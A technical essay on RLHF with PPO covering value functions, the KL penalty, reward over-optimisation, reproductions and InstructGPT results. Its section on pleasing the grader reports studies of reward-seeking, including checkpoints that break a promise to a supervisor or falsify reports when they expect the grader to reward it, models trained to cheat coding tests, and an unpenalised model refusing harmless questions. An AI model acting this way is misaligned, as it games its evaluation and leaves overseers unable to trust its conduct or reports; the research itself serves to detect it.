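The value function and the policy both read the prompt and the response so far, so they can share one network with two outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues had them do in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own parameters because its early updates could otherwise damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. The value function's errors are large at the start of PPO, and in a shared network, correcting them would change the same weights that produce fluent text.

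In their comparison, the separate network reached a clearly higher reward than the shared one. This reward was the reward model's score, which PPO was optimising, and the comparison did not use human judgements. The separate design needs memory for another full-sized network.

Keeping the value function separate from the policy also meant it could start as a copy of the reward model. Lambert calls this the standard that InstructGPT established, although some developers start from the supervised model with a new output layer. Starting from the reward model makes sense because both networks read text and return a number related to its quality.

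But the reward model was trained to score only finished text. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list the scores one reward model gives at different points in a summary: −4.87 after the first token, 0.24 just before the end marker and 0.65 at the end marker. Only the last score is meaningful. They report that the scores before the end are almost always negative.

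A value function that starts with these numbers predicts far too low a reward early in a response. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the second token in that summary would have an advantage of 0.65 + 4.87 = 5.52, and the end marker would have one of 0.41. Early tokens would get high advantages merely because of their position.

This practice seems to do little harm when the model writes short summaries, and Huang and colleagues kept it and consider it helpful for the first updates. It can do severe harm when the model writes long chains of reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model on competition mathematics with an automatic answer checker as the reward. They found that the bias in favour of early tokens led the model to write shorter and shorter responses, and its accuracy fell.

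They also found a fault in how the value function learns when λ is below 1. Its training target at each token is the estimated advantage plus its own earlier prediction, so the final reward also has less weight in the targets for earlier tokens. At λ = 0.95, a reward 500 tokens away has practically no direct influence.

Yuan and colleagues trained the value function on responses from a fixed policy before starting PPO, and they used λ = 1 for its targets while keeping λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With these two changes, the score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), a later method for training reasoning models, uses both changes, and Lambert notes that many developers now start training the value function before the first policy update.

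### Pretraining text and the two teams' settings

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made the model worse at some standard language tasks. To counter this, they mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, and called the variant PPO-ptx. The full objective is

average over prompts and responses of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ × average over pretraining text of [ log π(text) ]

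Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty. The second, weighted by γ, is the next-token objective on text from GPT-3's original training data. (In reinforcement learning γ usually stands for the discount, which both teams left out.) With γ = 0 the objective is plain PPO. In the paper, "InstructGPT" without qualification means the PPO-ptx models.

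For each minibatch, Ouyang and colleagues computed the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8, and added the two together before updating the weights. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, or about two million pretraining examples in all. They had also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised fine-tuning that produced the starting policy.

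The two teams' main settings were as follows:

| Setting | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 1.3 or 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion |
| Reward model and value function | same size as the policy | 6 billion each |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Pretraining coefficient γ | none | 27.8 |
| Episodes | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 (smaller policy), 256 (larger) | 512 |
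| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1, in minibatches of 64 |
| Learning rate | falls linearly | constant after 10 warm-up batches |

Ouyang and colleagues set the clip limit ε to 0.2. Their run had about 500 batches and 4,000 updates, and each of the 31,000 prompts appeared roughly eight times. Their lower β may not make the total penalty weaker, because the penalty applies at every token and their responses could be up to 1,000 tokens long, compared with 48 for the summaries in Stiennon et al.

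### Reproducing the pipeline

OpenAI's results were hard to repeat, partly because mistakes in this kind of code often let training run normally while the model learns the wrong thing. Lambert lists several, such as attaching the score to the wrong token or including the prompt's tokens in the loss.

Huang and colleagues chose the summarisation work to reproduce because summaries are short and comparatively easy to judge. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained each size with four random seeds, and published the code, the models and 25 implementation details. Among those they consider important are:

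- **Turning off dropout.** Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. With it on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, so PPO's ratios do not start at 1 and the KL charge is unreliable.
- **Keeping the end marker distinct from padding.** Programs pad short texts to a common length and tell the loss to ignore the padding. If the end marker doubles as padding, the loss ignores it too, and the model never learns to stop.
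- **A fixed score for unfinished summaries.** A summary without an end marker has no valid score, since the reward model learned to score only at that marker. Huang and colleagues give it −1, which they suspect the original team did as well. This also discourages rambling.
- **Whitening the advantages.** Subtracting the batch's mean advantage and dividing by its standard deviation keeps the size of the updates steady from one batch to the next.

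They give reasons for most of these without testing them. The exception is reward whitening, which rescales the rewards within each minibatch before PPO estimates the advantages. They ran PPO with and without whitening. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but did about as well as the others after controlling for length.

Their main result is that the original trends with model size hold. Larger supervised models wrote summaries closer to the human references by ROUGE. Reward models agreed with the labellers 62.8% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Larger PPO-trained models also beat the human-written references more often, nearly 80% of the time for the best of the largest models. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

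They managed this with one learning rate for all three stages and all model sizes, whereas the original team searched for a suitable rate each time. This suggests that the method is less sensitive to tuning than its reputation implies, provided the code is correct.

Two differences from the original limit the comparison. First, GPT-3.5 judged the summaries instead of people. It chose PPO's summaries more often the longer they were, which may reflect its own bias, but it preferred them to the supervised model's at every length. Second, the prompts differed. Stiennon and colleagues drew on about 288,000 posts, less a validation share. This set was larger than the one for supervised fine-tuning because PPO needs no reference summaries, so they could keep posts whose summaries they had filtered out. Huang and colleagues guessed that the original team had reused the fine-tuning posts, so they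 went through about 117,000 posts more than eight times.

The reproduction also suggests that PPO changes little of the text. The researchers checked sample summaries and found that most tokens were the ones the original pretrained model would have ranked first at that point. Both the supervised and PPO models differed from the pretrained model mainly in how they began a summary and in the fact that they ended it.

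In two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters, the policy moved unusually far from the reference model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and began to write summaries without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs reached a higher reward than the other two, even after subtracting the KL penalty, so they did better on the objective that PPO optimises.

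## What does the KL penalty do, and when does optimisation go too far?

The KL penalty did not prevent the summaries without spaces, because it only subtracts from the reward as the policy diverges from the reference model, and a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh that subtraction. At a β of 0.05, a divergence of 85 reduces the reward by 4.25 points.

### Two purposes in one term

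Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages the policy to explore and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, since nobody has checked the reward model's scores on anything else.

Writing out the logarithm of the ratio splits the penalty into two parts:

−β × KL = β × (entropy of the policy) + β × (average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's outputs)

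Entropy, the first part, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is zero for a policy that always writes the same response, so this part serves the first purpose. The second part is higher when the policy writes responses to which the reference model assigns high probability, which serves the second purpose. Both parts are needed because maximising entropy alone would produce random text, and maximising the likelihood part alone would produce only the reference model's single most probable response. Without a reward, the sum of the two parts is highest when the policy equals the reference model.

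### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]. The policy that maximises it has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes three steps:

1. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
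2. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).
3. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. So the objective is highest when π = π*.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites earlier work that reads RLHF this way. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies every term and Z by the same factor, which cancels, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. DPO, a later method, uses the same formula to train on comparisons directly.

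To see how β works, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. The third score is a mistake, and that response is really worth 0, the same as the first.

| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of response 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Probability of response 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
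| Probability of response 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 2.37 |
| Average reward-model score | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Average true value | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

As β falls, the reward model's score keeps rising. The true value rises a little at first, because response 2 is better than response 1, then falls as the policy shifts towards the overrated response. This fall in true value while the score still rises is called over-optimisation. The KL penalty applies whether or not the reward model's scores are right, so it limits real improvements as well as over-optimisation.

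At the optimum, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05 that is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the optimum at the settings OpenAI used is very far from the reference model for any prompt where scores differ much. PPO runs for a limited number of episodes and may not reach it, so how far the model moves depends on the length of training as well as on β.

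Developers therefore choose β by experiment. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02, even when pretraining text was mixed into the training. In *SuperHF* (2023), PPO reached its lowest reward with no penalty (−2.86) and its highest at a coefficient of 0.2 (−1.85), which the paper attributes to unstable training at low values. The paper also proposes a supervised alternative to PPO. Without the penalty, a model trained this way answered a question about how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream by saying that the content violated "our community standards". It gave that answer, or a close variant, to nearly every hostile test question and to some harmless ones. Refusals presumably scored well on the hostile questions, and there was no penalty to keep the model close to its original answers on the harmless ones.

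### Quality rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against their reward model by training policies with different KL coefficients and asking labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written references. The policy's KL divergence from the supervised model was 3.8 with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19 with 0.05. One policy reached a divergence of 250.

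With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, their preference was lower than the reward model predicted, and then declined. With the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

The experiment used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 47,000 of the eventual 64,832 comparisons. The only PPO summaries in that training data came from a policy at a divergence of 1.8, so most of the policies tested produced text unlike anything in it. The team then had labellers compare summaries from these more heavily optimised policies, adding over 8,000 such comparisons to the final reward model's training data. The final policies had divergences of 18 and 14, within the range those comparisons covered. The new labels may therefore have protected the published models as much as the penalty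 did, though the team did not test the two separately.

### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can also improve outputs without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is slow, because every answer requires N samples, but it is simple and depends only on the order of the scores.

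The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the supervised model is log N − (N−1)/N. We can derive this by giving each response a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score. For a single sample, every rank is equally likely, while the best of N has the density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the best of N, which is log N + (N−1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u is −1/N. The result is exact if no two responses tie, and an upper bound otherwise.

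Choosing the best of 8 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.2, the best of 64 gives 3.2, and the best of 512 gives 5.2. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so matching the larger summarisation policy's divergence of 14 would take more than three million samples per post.

Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, using best-of-N with N up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model. Labellers judged best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

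### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Plotting these curves precisely takes more human judgements than is practical to collect, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. This gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because gold scores are much easier to collect than human judgements, they could measure them throughout optimisation.

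They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score to zero at the start. Two curves fitted the results. Their coefficients, a and b below, depend on the reward model, and setting each curve's derivative to zero gives the position of its peak.

| Method | Gold score | Peak at | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d × (a − b × d) | d = a / 2b | a² / 4b |
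| PPO | d × (a − b × log d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |

In both formulas, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The PPO curve declines more slowly because log d grows more slowly than d. The paper acknowledges that the PPO formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

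The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For PPO, the coefficient *a* was the same at every size while *b* fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models mainly delayed the decline. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Quadrupling the data brought a gain, but training four times on the same data did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, which the team had not expected.

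Their result on the KL penalty doesn't fit the standard account well. They ran most experiments without a penalty, and adding one did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The policy stopped moving sooner, as if they had ended training early, and at each distance the proxy score was more inflated than without the penalty. They warn that this could depend heavily on the other settings. The result also doesn't rule out another benefit, since stopping the policy at the right distance is very useful if one doesn't know in advance when to stop.

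Gao and colleagues connect the curves to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise explains part of the gap between predicted and true gains, because some outputs score highly only because the reward model overrated them by chance. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this alone would never make quality fall. They attribute the fall, and the coefficient b, mostly to policies producing outputs unlike the reward model's training data. A reward model's bias towards longer answers is one example.

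This reading supports collecting new comparisons during training. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each one, the PPO formula predicts an extra gold score of b × d × log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. The prediction must fail when the stages get very short.

The design measures the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. That second gap can be large, as it was in 2019 when labellers rewarded copying. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. Still, the PPO curve has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that have no separate reward model,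 using GPT-4 as the judge, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

### How much distance the data can support

The square root in these laws can be explained by assuming that rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Reweighting the curve by exp(r/β) raises its average by σ²/β without changing its width, and the KL divergence of that shift is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives an average reward gain of σ × √(2 × KL), so each further unit of reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence than the last.

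Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a second limit, set by the number of comparisons M. In their mathematical model, each response has its own independent reward. A response that no labeller compared is then worth the average as far as anyone can tell, so the policy can do no better than the best of the 2M or fewer responses in the data. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ × √(2 log n) above the average. The gain is therefore at most

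σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p reflects how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. On this account the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ignoring the constants, doubling the data from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 3%.

The model in the proof leaves out the fact that real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the experiments matter more than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score followed the square root of log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact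 that it grows slowly. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of finished samples that imitates the closed-form optimum, but left human labels and actual policy training for future work.

### Is KL distance the right thing to limit?

Best-of-N and PPO reach the same gold score at very different KL distances, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. KL grows with log N under best-of-N, and roughly with the square of the number of steps under PPO without a penalty. Changes to a policy that have nothing to do with quality can also increase KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO peaked higher.

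A more basic objection concerns rare, enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a tight limit on KL guarantees a good outcome. The answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how quickly extreme scores become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose that under the reference model, scores above t occur with probability 1/t², so a score above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million responses. Suppose the policy produces such responses once in 1,000 and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01. If rewards instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would need a divergence of 50. With still rarer and higher scores,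 the policy's average reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If those scores are errors, users see no benefit, since 999 responses in 1,000 in this example are unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty enough makes the optimal policy's true quality arbitrarily high. They acknowledge that independence is doubtful in practice. The bias towards length, for instance, is an error that correlates with quality over part of the range.

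The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The catastrophe is therefore possible in principle, but these models did not exhibit it, and training might not find a catastrophic policy even where one exists. A developer can also rule it out by capping the reward. Still, the argument shows that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works, because RLHF's success also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

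Researchers have proposed several replacements or supplements:

- **Another divergence.** KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which makes a huge ratio cheap. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. In the example above it would be about 100, where KL is 0.01.
- **Another thing to compare.** Kwa and colleagues report a proposal by Laidlaw and others to compare the situations that two policies reach and not the actions they take. They add that KL has the same weakness with heavy tails there too.
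- **Several reward models.** An ensemble scores each response with a number of reward models and can use a cautious figure, such as the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that ensembles and other pessimistic scores reduce over-optimisation. One of those papers says in its title that ensembles do not eliminate it, and models trained on the same labels can share the same mistakes.
- **A reward model that keeps up.** *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during PPO to correct for the change in the policy's outputs. Tuning β improved ordinary PPO's gold score, but it did not reach the retrained version's, either in the best score or in the score for a given KL.

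The last result fits what happened in the summarisation project. Keeping the policy close to the reward model's data addresses the same problem as bringing that data closer to the policy, but the second approach gives up less of the possible gain.

### Learning to please the grader

Gao and colleagues did not analyse the form of Goodhart's law in which the policy deliberately manipulates the measure. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. By 2026 researchers were testing for a related disposition, reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them.

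A model can over-optimise its reward without having any concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent that spun a boat in circles to collect points. A reward-seeker, on the other hand, may behave well. For instance, it may decline to fake a test result because it expects the grader to notice.

That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded one behaviour and the developer's leadership wanted the opposite. The other set reversed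 the roles. If the two copies then differ in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that trained capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average over 14 evaluations. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' choices changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and EU law.

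In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by using it. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it did not. A similar gap appeared in a test about falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, but did less well with the model trained to please users. They also tried it on models trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader on one style feature from 33 to 86 percentage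 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

It is too early to say how general this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so both results could be right. The variety of the training might matter. In *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, more varied training favours reward-seeking because reasoning about the grader works in every environment, whereas most other habits work in only a few. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) offers a formal framework for measuring such pressures.

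The grader in the o3 documents scored code automatically, so the findings apply only by analogy to a reward model trained on human comparisons. If they do carry over, the KL penalty is of limited use against the problem, because it compares only the probabilities of outputs. A policy that writes a good summary to satisfy the reward model can have exactly the same output probabilities as one that writes it for the reader.

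## What did the two papers' experiments show?

Stiennon and colleagues measured a model by how often labellers preferred its summary to the one the post's author had written. Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured how often labellers preferred a model's answer to one from a 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Both teams used models of GPT-3's generation, so their results are evidence of what the method added to those models, not of how well current models write.

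### Better summaries than the originals

The 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation policy won 61% of its comparisons with the post authors' own summaries, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 70%.

Length explains part of this, because the policies tended to write close to the 48-token limit and a longer summary can cover more of the story. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the preference expected at equal length. The correction lowered the policies' results by about 5 points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of the gap between the larger policy and the supervised model of the same size.

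Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies scored higher than the supervised models on all four, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' own summaries and 20% for the supervised model. It also had not returned to the copying seen in 2019. About 46% of its word pairs appeared in the post in the same order, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 49%.

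In a published NeurIPS review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer objected that the team had not tested its claim that ROUGE is a poor guide to quality, since its models did well both on ROUGE and with people. The evidence is mixed. On Reddit posts, the policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models, even though labellers preferred the policies. On news articles, the models with higher ROUGE scores were also the ones labellers rated higher. The team showed that picking the best of many samples by ROUGE works badly, but it did not run the test the reviewer proposed, which was reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward.

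The same reviewer asked whether anyone had tested the claim that collecting labels in batches works better than collecting them online. Nobody had tested it, and the team had changed the model size, the labelling and the value network together since 2019, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes.

### News articles without news training

The researchers also gave news articles to the models they had trained on Reddit posts. Labellers rated the results as follows:

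| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model, supervised on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |
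| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained to imitate Reddit summaries did slightly worse on news than one with no summarisation training. The policy trained with human feedback did nearly as well as a model trained on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. Ratings of this policy's summaries were 0.87 points higher for each extra 100 characters. If that trend held, about 33 more characters would have raised its rating to that of the reference summaries.

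However, the references were weak, since labellers preferred the article's first three sentences. The NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the models were ineffective on news or the dataset was faulty. Stiennon and colleagues had checked a sample of 143 judgements and found 20 in which labellers rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. This is probably because the references are "highlights" from news sites, written for people who have already seen the headline. So the dataset is at least partly at fault, but the policy still did not beat copying the first three sentences of news articles.

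### Following instructions

Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3, and the team used the prompt that the reward model scored highest.

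The customers had written these prompts for early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and the results barely changed. It also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. InstructGPT won 78% of the time against the FLAN version and 79% against the T0 version. These collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, while about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

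InstructGPT also made up less than GPT-3 on closed tasks, such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labellers found invented content in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues reported in their preprint that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but wrote only "more often" in the version published at NeurIPS. Two of TruthfulQA's creators had told them that the benchmark's automatic scoring overstated the gains. Human judges found a small but significant improvement, except in the smallest InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

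To measure toxicity, the team had the models continue sentences and scored the results with an automatic classifier called Perspective. Some runs began with an instruction to be polite and respectful, others with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. At 175 billion parameters the average scores were:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
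| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when prompted to be respectful, and far more toxic when prompted to be offensive, because it followed both kinds of instruction more closely. In a separate human evaluation, the supervised model was the least toxic, but labellers also liked its continuations least, and the researchers suspect that many were very short or broken.

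The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model that gives both sentences the same probability has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and lower entropy counts as more bias. On pairs like the mechanic example, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 rose to 0.796 and InstructGPT fell to 0.696. The measure is crude because a model that gives the less stereotyped sentence a much higher probability also gets a low score.

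### What PPO added to the demonstrations

The comparisons with GPT-3 measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Win rates against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model show the effect of each stage more clearly. GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did better, and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations (the labellers' example answers) improved on both. The InstructGPT model of the same size beat that supervised model 73% of the time. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to these preferences, so the further gain came from PPO and the reward model.

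*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) converts the same human judgements into equivalent increases in scale. It estimates that supervised fine-tuning was equivalent to more than a 30-fold increase, and RLHF to more than a further 130-fold increase. The second figure is roughly the ratio of the largest model to the smallest, so the range of models tested probably determined it. It also applies only to labellers' preferences on customers' prompts, not to general ability.

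But some of InstructGPT's advantage in the 73% result may come from additional human input rather than reinforcement learning. The supervised model learned only from example answers, while InstructGPT also benefited from the larger set of rankings.

The gap is wider in the summarisation work. Its supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, while its reward model learned from the judgments of people the researchers had trained and paid. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model earned top marks about as often as the summaries it imitated, which suggests that better examples would have improved it. A supervised model can even surpass its examples, as T5 did when summarising news.

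Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fair test, labellers would have had to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries, and say that this was prohibitively expensive. They also argue that reward modelling is more likely to scale to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or time. That is a good reason to develop the method, since people can often judge what they cannot easily produce. But without the fair test, it is unclear how much of the difference between 61% and 43% came from the method and how much from better data.

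Their baselines also had a smaller handicap. For historical reasons, the team trained the supervised models with less precise weights than the policies, and forgot to correct this before the human evaluations. The team estimates that this affected the training loss by as much as a model size difference of less than 20%, far too little to explain the results.

A second NeurIPS reviewer wanted more comparisons with other groups' systems, particularly PEGASUS, a model designed for summarisation. According to the paper's appendix, PEGASUS was much smaller, at 500 million parameters, and its creators had found its summaries worse than human references. The team had a limited budget for evaluation and chose its own models and T5 instead.

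Later work gives more evidence that reinforcement learning helps but does not supply the missing baseline. PPO also beat supervised fine-tuning in the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, but the supervised model was again trained to imitate Reddit users. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, concludes that supervised fine-tuning can work without the rest of the pipeline but has significant limitations. It also describes a 70-billion-parameter system whose developers skipped the demonstrations and started reinforcement learning from a prompted model. They did not compare this with starting from a fine-tuned model, so the value of the demonstrations is also uncertain.

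### Lower benchmark scores and their repair

Labellers preferred the PPO models, but the same models lost ground on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a cost in ability that could tempt developers to use less aligned models. The few-shot scores at 175 billion parameters were:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
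| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

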